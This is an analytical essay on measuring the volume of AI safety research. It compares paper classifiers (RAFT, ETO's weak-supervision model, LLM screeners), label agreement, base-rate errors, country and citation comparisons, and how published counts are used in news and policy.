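The size of the gain from similar examples is uncertain because it was measured on only 50 records. When Alex and colleagues changed the number of similar examples, the score ranged from 0.586 with 49 examples to 0.672 with five. AdaBoost's score on the same records ranged from 0.451 to 0.699 as they changed the depth of its decision trees. Across all 11 jobs, similar examples raised the average score only from 0.593 to 0.622, and they lowered the score on four. They probably did help with safety papers, but repeating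 the test on 50 different records might show a much smaller improvement.

### Later models on the same task

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the 50 examples instead of putting them in a prompt. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added numbers that strengthen or weaken signals inside it. Their method, T-Few, scored 0.736 on the safety papers with a model about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3. Training it for one task took about half an hour and cost about $2. Alex and colleagues had spent about $2,600 to run GPT-3 on all 11 test sets.

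*Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Aly, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents AuT-Few, a method that doesn't need a person to write the prompt. It reuses instructions from tasks the model has already learned, then searches for words that can stand for the two answers. It scored 0.742, compared with 0.703 with the prompts supplied with RAFT.

| Labeller | Year | Macro-averaged F1 |
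|---|---|---|
| Always the same class | 2021 | 0.344 |
| GPT-3 without examples | 2021 | 0.362 |
| AdaBoost | 2021 | 0.556 |
| Crowdworkers | 2021 | 0.609 |
| GPT-2 | 2021 | 0.612 |
| GPT-3 with examples | 2021 | 0.656 |
| T-Few (Liu and colleagues) | 2022 | 0.736 |
| AuT-Few with RAFT's prompts (Aly and colleagues) | 2023 | 0.703 |
| AuT-Few (Aly and colleagues) | 2023 | 0.742 |

Aly and colleagues report that in one run with a different underlying model, AuT-Few selected the word "agent" for safety papers and "learning" for the others. This makes some sense, since many safety abstracts discuss what an agent might do, and many of the rejected ones describe learning algorithms. But a program that separates papers this way is sorting them by vocabulary, and it could do well on the test without any evidence about why the researchers did the work.

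All of these systems are long out of date, and a language model from late 2026 would understand the abstracts far better. Its score on RAFT would still be hard to interpret. The database has been public since 2020, so a newer model's training data may include the labels. The model would also lose marks for correct answers where Riedel and Deibel had mislabelled a paper. A fair test of a current model needs recent papers and new labels.

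### The Observatory's classifier

The Emerging Technology Observatory, or ETO, applies a definition based on content, so its classifier doesn't have to detect motives. But it has to label far more papers. ETO's *Documentation* describes a collection of more than 280 million articles from all fields, of which the classifier labels the English-language ones about AI. ETO built it in 2023 in six steps:

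1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Some came from AI research in general and others from conferences and workshops likely to include safety work. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles again, and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.
2. The team added 15,000 unlabelled articles about AI. It set aside 15% of the combined collection for development and 15% for validation, and kept 70% for training.
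3. The team wrote "labelling functions", which are simple rules that vote on an article or abstain. A rule might vote for "safety" whenever an abstract contains "adversarial example". Of the final 83 rules, 69 looked for words, venues or dates, and 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. The team kept a rule only if at least 74% of its votes on the development set were correct.
4. Software combined the votes into a provisional "weak" label for each article in the training set, including the thousands that nobody had read. On the development set, an article received about five votes on average, and the rules contradicted each other on about 10% of articles.
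5. The team trained a classifier on the weak labels. It could then learn from many more articles than the staff had time to read, at the price of some wrong labels.
6. The team compared the classifier's answers with the staff's labels in the validation set, and then ran it on the whole collection.

On the validation set, the classifier identified safety articles with 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall, for an F1 of 76.3%. Its macro-averaged F1 was 82.5%. These results are respectable and better documented than those of most similar projects.

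They also imply two figures that ETO doesn't give. If the macro-average F1 is 82.5% and F1 for safety articles is 76.3%, F1 for the other articles must be 88.7%. Those scores fit together only if about 31% of the validation articles were safety articles and the classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the rest. Safety is a much smaller share of AI research as a whole. If that share were 5% and the error rates stayed the same, then out of 10,000 articles the classifier would accept 399 of the 500 safety articles and about 1,240 others. Its precision would be 24%, and its count of safety articles would be more than three times the true number.

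The real figure is probably better than that. The staff's sample included work from safety-related workshops, where near misses are common, and an ordinary paper on translation or image compression should be easier for the classifier to reject. Still, the validation scores don't apply directly to the whole collection, and measuring the error there would require a fresh sample from it. ETO warns in *Still a drop in the bucket* that the model sometimes produces false positives and that its numbers are estimates.

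By the same arithmetic, the classifier matched the staff's label on about 85% of the validation articles. Two trained analysts using a long written definition agreed on only 75% of the articles they both labelled. The samples were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better classifier would not remove much of the uncertainty.

### Language models as screeners in 2025 and 2026

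Newer projects mostly skip the labelling functions and ask a language model directly. The makers of a tracker released in 2026 had DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at the three largest machine learning conferences. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning the risks of advanced systems and of systems with the wrong goals
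- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability or monitoring, and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper. The makers looked for the organisations and funders behind the safety papers afterwards, in a separate step that used the full text. This is better than showing the labeller every field, because an author's employer had no direct influence on the label.

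The makers also published their instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, so a reader who disagrees with a label can see how the model interpreted the paper. This helps readers find errors but doesn't measure how common they are. The makers revised the instructions until the results seemed fair by their own criteria, and they report no precision or recall for the labels. Some distinctions between the classes are also slight. The tracker counts interpretability as safety but puts explainability in another class, although many researchers use the two words for the same work.

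Even a small error rate can matter a lot here. The model labelled 55,794 papers and accepted 2,328. If it wrongly accepted just 1% of the papers that didn't belong, that would be more than 500 papers, or almost a quarter of the papers it accepted. Detecting an error rate that low would require checking several hundred labels by hand.

Corm (2026) used a similar method in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, starting from about 350 papers and collecting some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about AI safety. Corm reports no check against human labels. To save money, Corm also switched partway through to a cheaper model, which did about 70% of the work. Two models may differ slightly in what they count as AI safety, so part of any trend in such a database could come from the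 change of model.

*The Guardrail* is a website that uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to filter new preprints. Its maker thinks the model catches most relevant papers but acknowledges both false positives and false negatives. This is probably good enough for a reading list, since a reader can skip an irrelevant paper in seconds. In *S2ORC Safety*, matthewkenney took more care over omissions. A version of GPT-5.4 first screened whole groups of similar computer science papers, then labelled individual papers and rechecked suspicious exclusions, producing a set of 16,806 papers. Rechecking is a good idea because wrongly excluded papers are otherwise very hard to notice.

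ETO has used language models to classify research on chips and on language models, but not on safety. It used two prompts with Gemini 1.5 Flash, one to summarise the abstract in a sentence covering the motivation, problem and methods, and another to classify the paper from that summary alone. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, from ETO's parent centre, CSET at Georgetown, describes the method, which needs far fewer hand-labelled papers. It looks well suited to the motivation test because the summary is meant to include a motive. But if an abstract gives no motive, the model has to leave it out or supply a plausible one, and it can't distinguish a stated motive from an invented one when it classifies the paper, because it uses only the summary.

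These projects are good evidence that language models can sort tens of thousands of abstracts cheaply, but poor evidence of how accurately they do it. ETO's 2023 classifier used older technology, but outsiders can estimate its errors from its published validation scores.

### What a title and abstract leave out

A classifier has to label some articles from the title alone because no abstract is available. ETO has an English abstract for only 41% of the articles in its collection and no abstract in any language for 51%. Recent AI papers are surely better covered.

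When a paper has an abstract, it usually describes a problem, a method and a result, so a researcher who worries about transformative AI could write the same abstract as one who wants a better product. The tracker's makers considered scoring papers by their relevance to existential risk, a related judgement, but found that language models did this poorly and that people sometimes contradicted each other.

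Authors also choose their words for an audience. Some don't mention transformative AI, which Riedel and Deibel's rule allows for, and others may add a sentence about safety because reviewers or funders like it. Where a paper appears can also affect its label. Jacob Steinhardt's "Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification", one of the 50 RAFT examples, is labelled positive, but a labeller who saw the original post might well have rejected it. The post is about the problems statistical models cause when their assumptions are wrong. The Alignment Forum later reposted it in a series on teaching human values to machines, and the abstract in the record begins with a note by the series editor, Rohin Shah, that explains the connection to AI. Without the note, much of the abstract reads like ordinary advice on machine learning.

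A classifier could get around these problems by using author names and venues. Six of the 50 examples come from the Alignment Forum or its sister site LessWrong, and all six are positive, so a program could label them correctly from the web address alone. AdaBoost could have done this, since Alex and colleagues joined all the fields of a record into one text before counting its words. They removed authors and web addresses from GPT-3's prompts, but only because they expected those fields to add little.

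Shortcuts may have affected the original labels as well. The psychologist Tom Griffiths co-wrote four of the examples, all about how people think and decide. Three are labelled negative. The fourth, on predicting people's choices in economic experiments, is labelled positive, and it is the only one Stuart Russell also co-wrote. Russell leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the organisations whose output Riedel and Deibel collected. Four records are too few to prove that his name affected the label, and there may have been a good reason to label the paper positive. But if Riedel and Deibel did sometimes rely on names, a program that learned to do the same would score higher.

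Changing one thing at a time can reveal shortcuts. The same program can label a few hundred records as they are, then with authors, addresses and venues removed, and then with a word such as "safety" added to or deleted from the abstract. If many labels change even though the research is the same, the program is responding to presentation. Some of these fields are still needed, because the venue is the best evidence that the *New York Times* article was not for researchers. A labeller could judge the subject without the venue and see it only when judging the audience.

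### Checking the labels

As a first check, two people who know the inclusion rule should independently label the same random sample of papers. Several hundred would be a reasonable number. They should mark each paper "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" and give a short reason, such as a missing abstract or an unclear motive.

Their rate of agreement needs a correction for luck, because two people who answered at random would still agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa is the usual statistic:

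κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of papers on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. ETO's readers agreed on 75% of articles. If each marked 31% as safety research, chance agreement would be 0.31² + 0.69², or 57%, and kappa would be about 0.42, which is only moderate agreement by common rules of thumb. If each had marked 5% as safety research, chance agreement would be over 90%, and 75% agreement would be below chance. A rate of agreement therefore means little unless the labellers also publish the share of papers they marked as safety research.

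If kappa is low, the labellers should first examine the rule. Their reasons for their labels will often show that most of the disagreement comes from a few subjects, such as interpretability or the fairness of present systems, and adding a sentence to the rule may settle these cases. The labellers should then test the revised rule on a new sample, since they have already discussed the old one.

Experts should read the full text of papers in the "ambiguous" class, including the introduction and acknowledgements. At least one expert should work on the paper's subject, as the dispute between Riedel and Steinhardt over provable robustness showed. If the experts still disagree, the paper should stay ambiguous. If a collection has 60 clear safety papers and 40 ambiguous ones, reporting a count of 60 to 100 is more honest than reporting a single number that depends on who broke the ties.

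Once the human labels are reliable enough, they can be used to test a program. This requires separate samples of the papers it accepts and the papers it rejects. Suppose a program accepts 500 papers out of 10,000. Experts check 200 of the accepted papers and find that 160 belong, so precision is about 80% and the program has found about 400 safety papers. They also check 400 of the 9,500 rejected papers and find that four, or 1%, belong. This suggests that the program missed about 95 safety papers, so its recall is about 81% (400 of 495).

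The second estimate is much less certain than the first. Four papers out of 400 is so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The program might have missed anywhere from fewer than 30 safety papers to more than 240, so its recall could be between 62% and 94%. A team with limited time should therefore spend most of it checking the rejected papers, and repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

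## Reading the counts

Published counts of AI safety papers range from a few hundred to more than 50,000. They use different rules, sources and years, so they can all be roughly right.

| Count | What qualifies | Where the papers come from | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 database | Work motivated by the safety of transformative AI | Formal research by 17 safety organisations | 2016–2020 | About 360 works |
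| ETO, previous edition | Work on getting AI to do its job with few harmful side effects | English-language AI articles worldwide | 2018–2023 | About 45,000, or 2% of AI research |
| ETO, current edition | The same | The same, with revised data | 2019–2024 | About 56,000, or 3% |
| 2026 tracker | Work on the risks of advanced or misaligned systems | Papers accepted at three machine learning conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 of 55,794, or 4.2% |

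The figure of 56,000 safety articles is an inference. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO)'s Research Almanac gives no world total for 2019 to 2024, but it lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and puts them at 21% of the total. The same calculation with ETO's figures for AI as a whole gives about 1.8 million articles, so safety makes up about 3%. ETO's earlier estimate, for 2018 to 2023, was 2%.

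### Why the counts don't contradict one another

The database and ETO differ mainly in what they are meant to count. ETO includes papers on biased hiring software, unexplained decisions and noisy data. Most of these would fail the motivation test, so the two totals are unlikely to be close.

The tracker's share, 4.2%, is higher than ETO's despite its narrower rule, mainly because it includes more recent years. Safety's share of accepted papers at the three conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and three quarters of the tracker's safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, which ETO's figures don't cover. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the tracker has 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, which is lower than ETO's share for the same years. The comparison is still loose because the two shares have different denominators. ETO's AI articles include nearly 200,000 on medicine, according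 to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and few of those would appear at a machine learning conference.

For 2019, the database has 92 technical safety papers and the tracker has nine. The tracker leaves out journals, preprints, workshops and every other conference, so it would have far fewer papers even if it used Riedel and Deibel's rule.

*Whose Safety?* provides a better check on the tracker. It applied a similarly narrow rule to ten conferences and found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290.

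| Year | Tracker, three conferences | *Whose Safety?*, ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The agreement is reassuring, especially about the jump between 2023 and 2024. But the three conferences supplied 59% of the papers in *Whose Safety?*, and both projects used DeepSeek models to read titles and abstracts. If those models tend to misclassify some kind of ordinary paper as safety research, both counts will be too high.

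### Small errors among many papers

When safety research is rare, a classifier that makes few mistakes can still produce a badly wrong total. Suppose researchers publish 1,000,000 AI papers, and 20,000 (2%) are safety research. A classifier with 80% recall finds 16,000 of them. If it also wrongly accepts 2% of the other 980,000 papers, it adds 19,600 more. Its total is 35,600 papers, of which only about 45% are safety research.

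The classifier's mistakes also create false growth. If the number of AI papers doubles to 2,000,000 while the number of safety papers stays at 20,000, the classifier still finds 16,000 safety papers, but it now wrongly labels 39,600 other papers as safety research. Its total rises by 56%, to 55,600.

Anyone who knows the error rates can correct the total. Let p be the true share of safety papers, r the recall, and f the share of other papers that the classifier wrongly accepts. The share it selects is

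q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.0356 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) gives back the true 2%.

ETO reports a recall of about 80% and selects about 3% of AI articles, but the answer depends heavily on f, which nobody has measured on the whole collection.

| Other papers wrongly accepted | Implied true share | Selected papers that belong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% | 100% |
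| 0.5% | 3.1% | 84% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 68% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 34% |

In the Almanac, the classifier selects only 3% of all AI articles, so f must be far below the 13% that ETO's validation scores implied. Among AI articles with Indian authors, it selects just 1.2%, including both correct and incorrect selections. If it wrongly selects articles from other countries at no higher a rate, f is at most about 1.2%, and the true share by ETO's definition is between 2% and 4%. That assumption could fail, since American articles may include more that are close enough to safety research for the classifier to select them wrongly.

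### The fall in 2020

Riedel and Deibel found that the safety organisations produced 73 formal papers on technical safety in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Across all organisations, the database has 92 such papers for 2019 and 82 for 2020, so papers with no link to a safety organisation rose from 19 to 32. When Riedel and Deibel included blog posts and other web content, the count rose from 125 to 161. A donor who saw only the first pair of figures might have concluded that the safety organisations were becoming less productive.

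| What counts | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal technical papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal technical papers from anyone | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| With web content included | 125 | 161 | +29% |

The rise is no more reliable than the fall, because a blog post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, and Riedel and Deibel described their selection of posts as very haphazard.

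They considered several explanations for the fall but found none convincing. Conference papers on meta safety increased in the same year, which counts against the pandemic as an explanation, even though most of the missing papers were conference papers. Delays in finding new papers should have affected both categories. Their way of dating papers makes the fall even harder to explain. They date a preprint by when it first appeared, then change the date when a journal or conference publishes it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper that had been available since at least 2017, became a 2020 paper this way. Updating the database therefore adds old work to the latest year and lowers the totals for earlier years.

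Chance may have played some part. If papers appeared independently at a steady rate, two yearly counts adding up to 123 would typically differ by about √123, or 11. The organisations' fall of 23 is about twice that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The fall of 10 across all organisations is smaller than the typical difference of 13 for counts of that size. But one team may submit several papers to the same conference, so large swings are more common than they would be if papers were independent.

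Riedel and Deibel sensibly declined to compare individual organisations over time until they understood the fall, and warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from any of their data.

### Who writes the new papers

In the tracker, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with a retrievable full text had one. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, while the number without a link grew about two hundredfold, from 4 to 804. The tracker's makers concluded that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. They suggested that future efforts should focus mainly on making those researchers' work more useful, and less on increasing the number of papers.

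The 2019 share is based on so few papers that one more or less would change it by 11 percentage points. The 2026 share is more reliable. The people who compiled the counts estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only from 16% to about 17%. They also used a fixed list of organisations, so they would have counted any safety group missing from it as an outsider.

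The meaning of the trend depends on the inclusion rule. The tracker classifies papers by subject, and its largest subjects include interpretability, training models to behave as intended, and attacks on language models. Companies and universities have many reasons to study these besides concern about transformative AI, so many of the 804 outside papers might fail Riedel and Deibel's motivation test. Safety's share of accepted papers grew 25-fold between 2019 and 2026 if all the safety papers count, but about sevenfold, from 0.2% to 1.3%, if only the linked papers do.

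A link to a safety organisation is a poor substitute for the motivation test, as the dispute over DeepMind's robustness papers showed. The tracker's figures could mean that concern about advanced AI has spread through the universities, or that problems once studied only by safety organisations have become ordinary research. Both are probably partly true. Experts could estimate how much each contributes by applying the motivation test to a few hundred of the outside papers.

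### What citations measure

By ETO's count, the average safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Nine countries appear in both of ETO's top-ten tables for 2019 to 2024, and in all nine, safety articles also average more citations than AI articles in general. In the United States, the averages are 48 and 34. Safety research has grown faster than AI research overall in these countries, so its articles have probably had less time to collect citations, which makes their lead more impressive.

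The averages don't describe a typical article well. ETO defines top-cited safety articles as the 10% with the most citations in each year. American authors contributed to 1,643 of these, which average 235 citations. They make up 14% of American safety articles but receive about 68% of the citations to those articles. The other 86% average about 18 citations.

Citations measure attention, and Riedel and Deibel didn't equate attention with importance. They noticed that borderline papers, such as those on self-driving cars or interpreting neural networks, have wider audiences. ETO's definition includes many such papers. Its citation averages are good evidence that researchers heavily use work on robustness and explainability, but they don't show that anyone outside the safety organisations reads about the dangers of transformative AI.

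Ranking organisations by citations also requires a way to share the credit. Riedel and Deibel divided it equally. If a paper has 300 citations and links to three organisations, each gets 100, even if one did all the work and another paid for a single month of it. Any such formula undercounts organisations whose work may not be published or acknowledged. By 2020, MIRI no longer published its research by default, and BERI, a charity that supports university researchers, didn't require them to acknowledge its help.

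The organisation that ranks first in a count of papers can depend on how the papers are credited. When the tracker's makers credited each paper to the organisation that led it, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, came first with 48 papers, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When they counted every affiliation, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Company researchers often advise or co-write papers that other people lead, so a donor interested in mentoring would want a different list from one interested in original projects.

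### Comparing countries

ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024 let readers compare countries by total output and by the share of their AI research devoted to safety.

| Country | Safety articles | Share of world's safety articles | Safety as share of the country's AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 3.2% |
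| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1.2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 3.4% |

The counts include only articles with an English title or abstract, so they leave out articles published only in Chinese. ETO has also lost access to many China-based journals it used to cover. To match the American total, China would need about 5,060 safety articles missing from ETO's data, which would be 43% of China's actual output. That is a large share, but the data don't rule it out.

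The last column is less sensitive to language, because a missing Chinese article would usually be missing from both the safety count and the AI count. If safety is as common in Chinese-language AI research as in China's English-language AI research, China's share stays at 1.5% however many articles are missing. The American share is three times as high, and only a large difference between Chinese-language and English-language research, or a classifier that handles the two countries' papers very differently, would close that gap.

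American safety articles average 48 citations and Chinese ones 36, but this comparison is unfair to China. Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States, so the typical Chinese article is newer and has had less time to be cited. Growth rates can also mislead when a country starts with few articles. India's output grew by 1,481%, the fastest in the top ten. If that growth was steady, India's six-year total of 2,327 articles implies a rise from about 65 in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024.

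Changes between editions are easy to misread. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* found that 40% of safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had at least one American author. The next edition put this share at 30%, and the current one puts it at 21%. Between those last two editions, the number of American articles also fell, from 13,500 (30% of 45,000) to 11,829. It should have risen, because American output was growing and the newer figures drop 2018 and add 2024. This suggests that the editions' figures are not directly comparable.

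Revisions to the data probably explain most of the fall. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that staff had corrected authors' affiliations, which lowered some publication counts, and had stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of the articles in the collection. Part of the fall in share may still be real, since Chinese and Indian output grew much faster than American output. To find out how much, someone would have to apply the new method to the old years.

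Many articles also have no country listed in ETO's records. The shares of the ten leading countries add up to only 57%, even though an article with authors in two countries counts for both, so at least two fifths of safety articles have no known author in any of those ten. If affiliations are missing more often for some countries than others, the ranking will be off by an unknown amount.

The Emerging Technology Observatory warns against using its figures alone to decide which countries or organisations are "ahead". The figures leave out research that companies and armies keep secret, and they don't distinguish a minor article from one that changes how developers train their systems.

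### How news and policy have used the figures

In 2024, Semafor presented ETO's 2% figure as a sign that there was more talk about safety than research. It reported that safety accounted for 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021, and suggested that these low figures raised questions about public and private priorities. The article explained that ETO's definition was broad and that companies don't publish everything. It also gave the opposite reading, that 30,000 papers is a lot for such a young technology. The count can't settle which reading is right, because nobody has established what share of AI research should be about safety.

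*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, 2024) used a similar figure to argue for more funding. It said that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, citing ETO's Almanac and Toner and Acharya's study of citation clusters. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

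The broad definition suits their proposal fairly well, since the research they want funded includes robustness, interpretability and reducing bias. But a reader could easily mistake 1–3% for the far smaller share of research on the extreme risks in the title. *Whose Safety?* found 28 papers whose main subject was controlling untrustworthy AI, deceptive scheming by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That is 0.04% of the papers at the ten conferences it covered, although much of this work appears elsewhere.

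The 1–3% also shouldn't be compared directly with the proposed third, because the first is a share of papers and the second is a share of money. A single experiment on a large model can cost more than dozens of theoretical papers. The case for spending more may still be strong, but it depends on the size of the risks and the state of the research, which Bengio and colleagues also discuss.

*Whose Safety?* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the growth in safety papers, arguing that safety has overshadowed ethics in AI research. It reports that safety overtook ethics in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213. That lead of 69 papers is very small given how much the counts depend on labeling. The study counts interpretability, about a third of its safety papers, as safety, and most work on social bias in language models as ethics. A second model that checked whether each paper was centrally about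 safety or ethics agreed only moderately with the first (kappa 0.46), though a human reviewer usually sided with the first. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, safety leads by 1,255 to 836, and small changes in the labels would not reverse that.

Journalists who counted safety staff rather than papers met the same problem. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The data firm Glass.ai produced the estimate by searching online profiles, company websites and news articles. The first three companies called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. That may well be true, but by that definition almost any engineer could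 count as safety staff.

### When the label brings money or standing

If funders reward work called "safety research", people have a reason to use the name more freely. Suppose a company spends $900 million a year on AI research and calls $60 million of it safety. To reach the one-third target of Bengio and colleagues, it could fund $240 million of new safety work or relabel $240 million of its existing work on accuracy and reliability as safety, and its annual report would look the same either way.

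Ren and colleagues called this kind of presentation "safetywashing". The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no science of safe AI* argues that safetywashing already makes real progress in safety hard to assess. None of the paper counts can measure how common it is, because they depend largely on how authors present their work.

Academic careers create a weaker version of the same incentive. After building a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers, Corm wrote in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that most did not seem substantive, and blamed a system that rewards researchers for publishing novel papers and collecting citations. This is the impression of one person who had only recently entered the field, but it fits the tracker's data, which show that most new papers come from outside the safety organisations, where researchers may choose a popular topic for ordinary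 career reasons.

A count can also rise because researchers become more candid. Riedel and Deibel's rule allowed for researchers who kept quiet about transformative AI. As the subject became respectable, those researchers could start to mention it in their abstracts, and a classifier would then find papers it would previously have missed. Their research would not have changed, but its label would be more accurate.

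An outside auditor can deal with much of the problem in budgets by fixing the inclusion rule in advance and applying it to project descriptions from before and after the money became available. If the company in the example had moved its accuracy research under the safety heading, the auditor would find the same projects in both years and report no increase.
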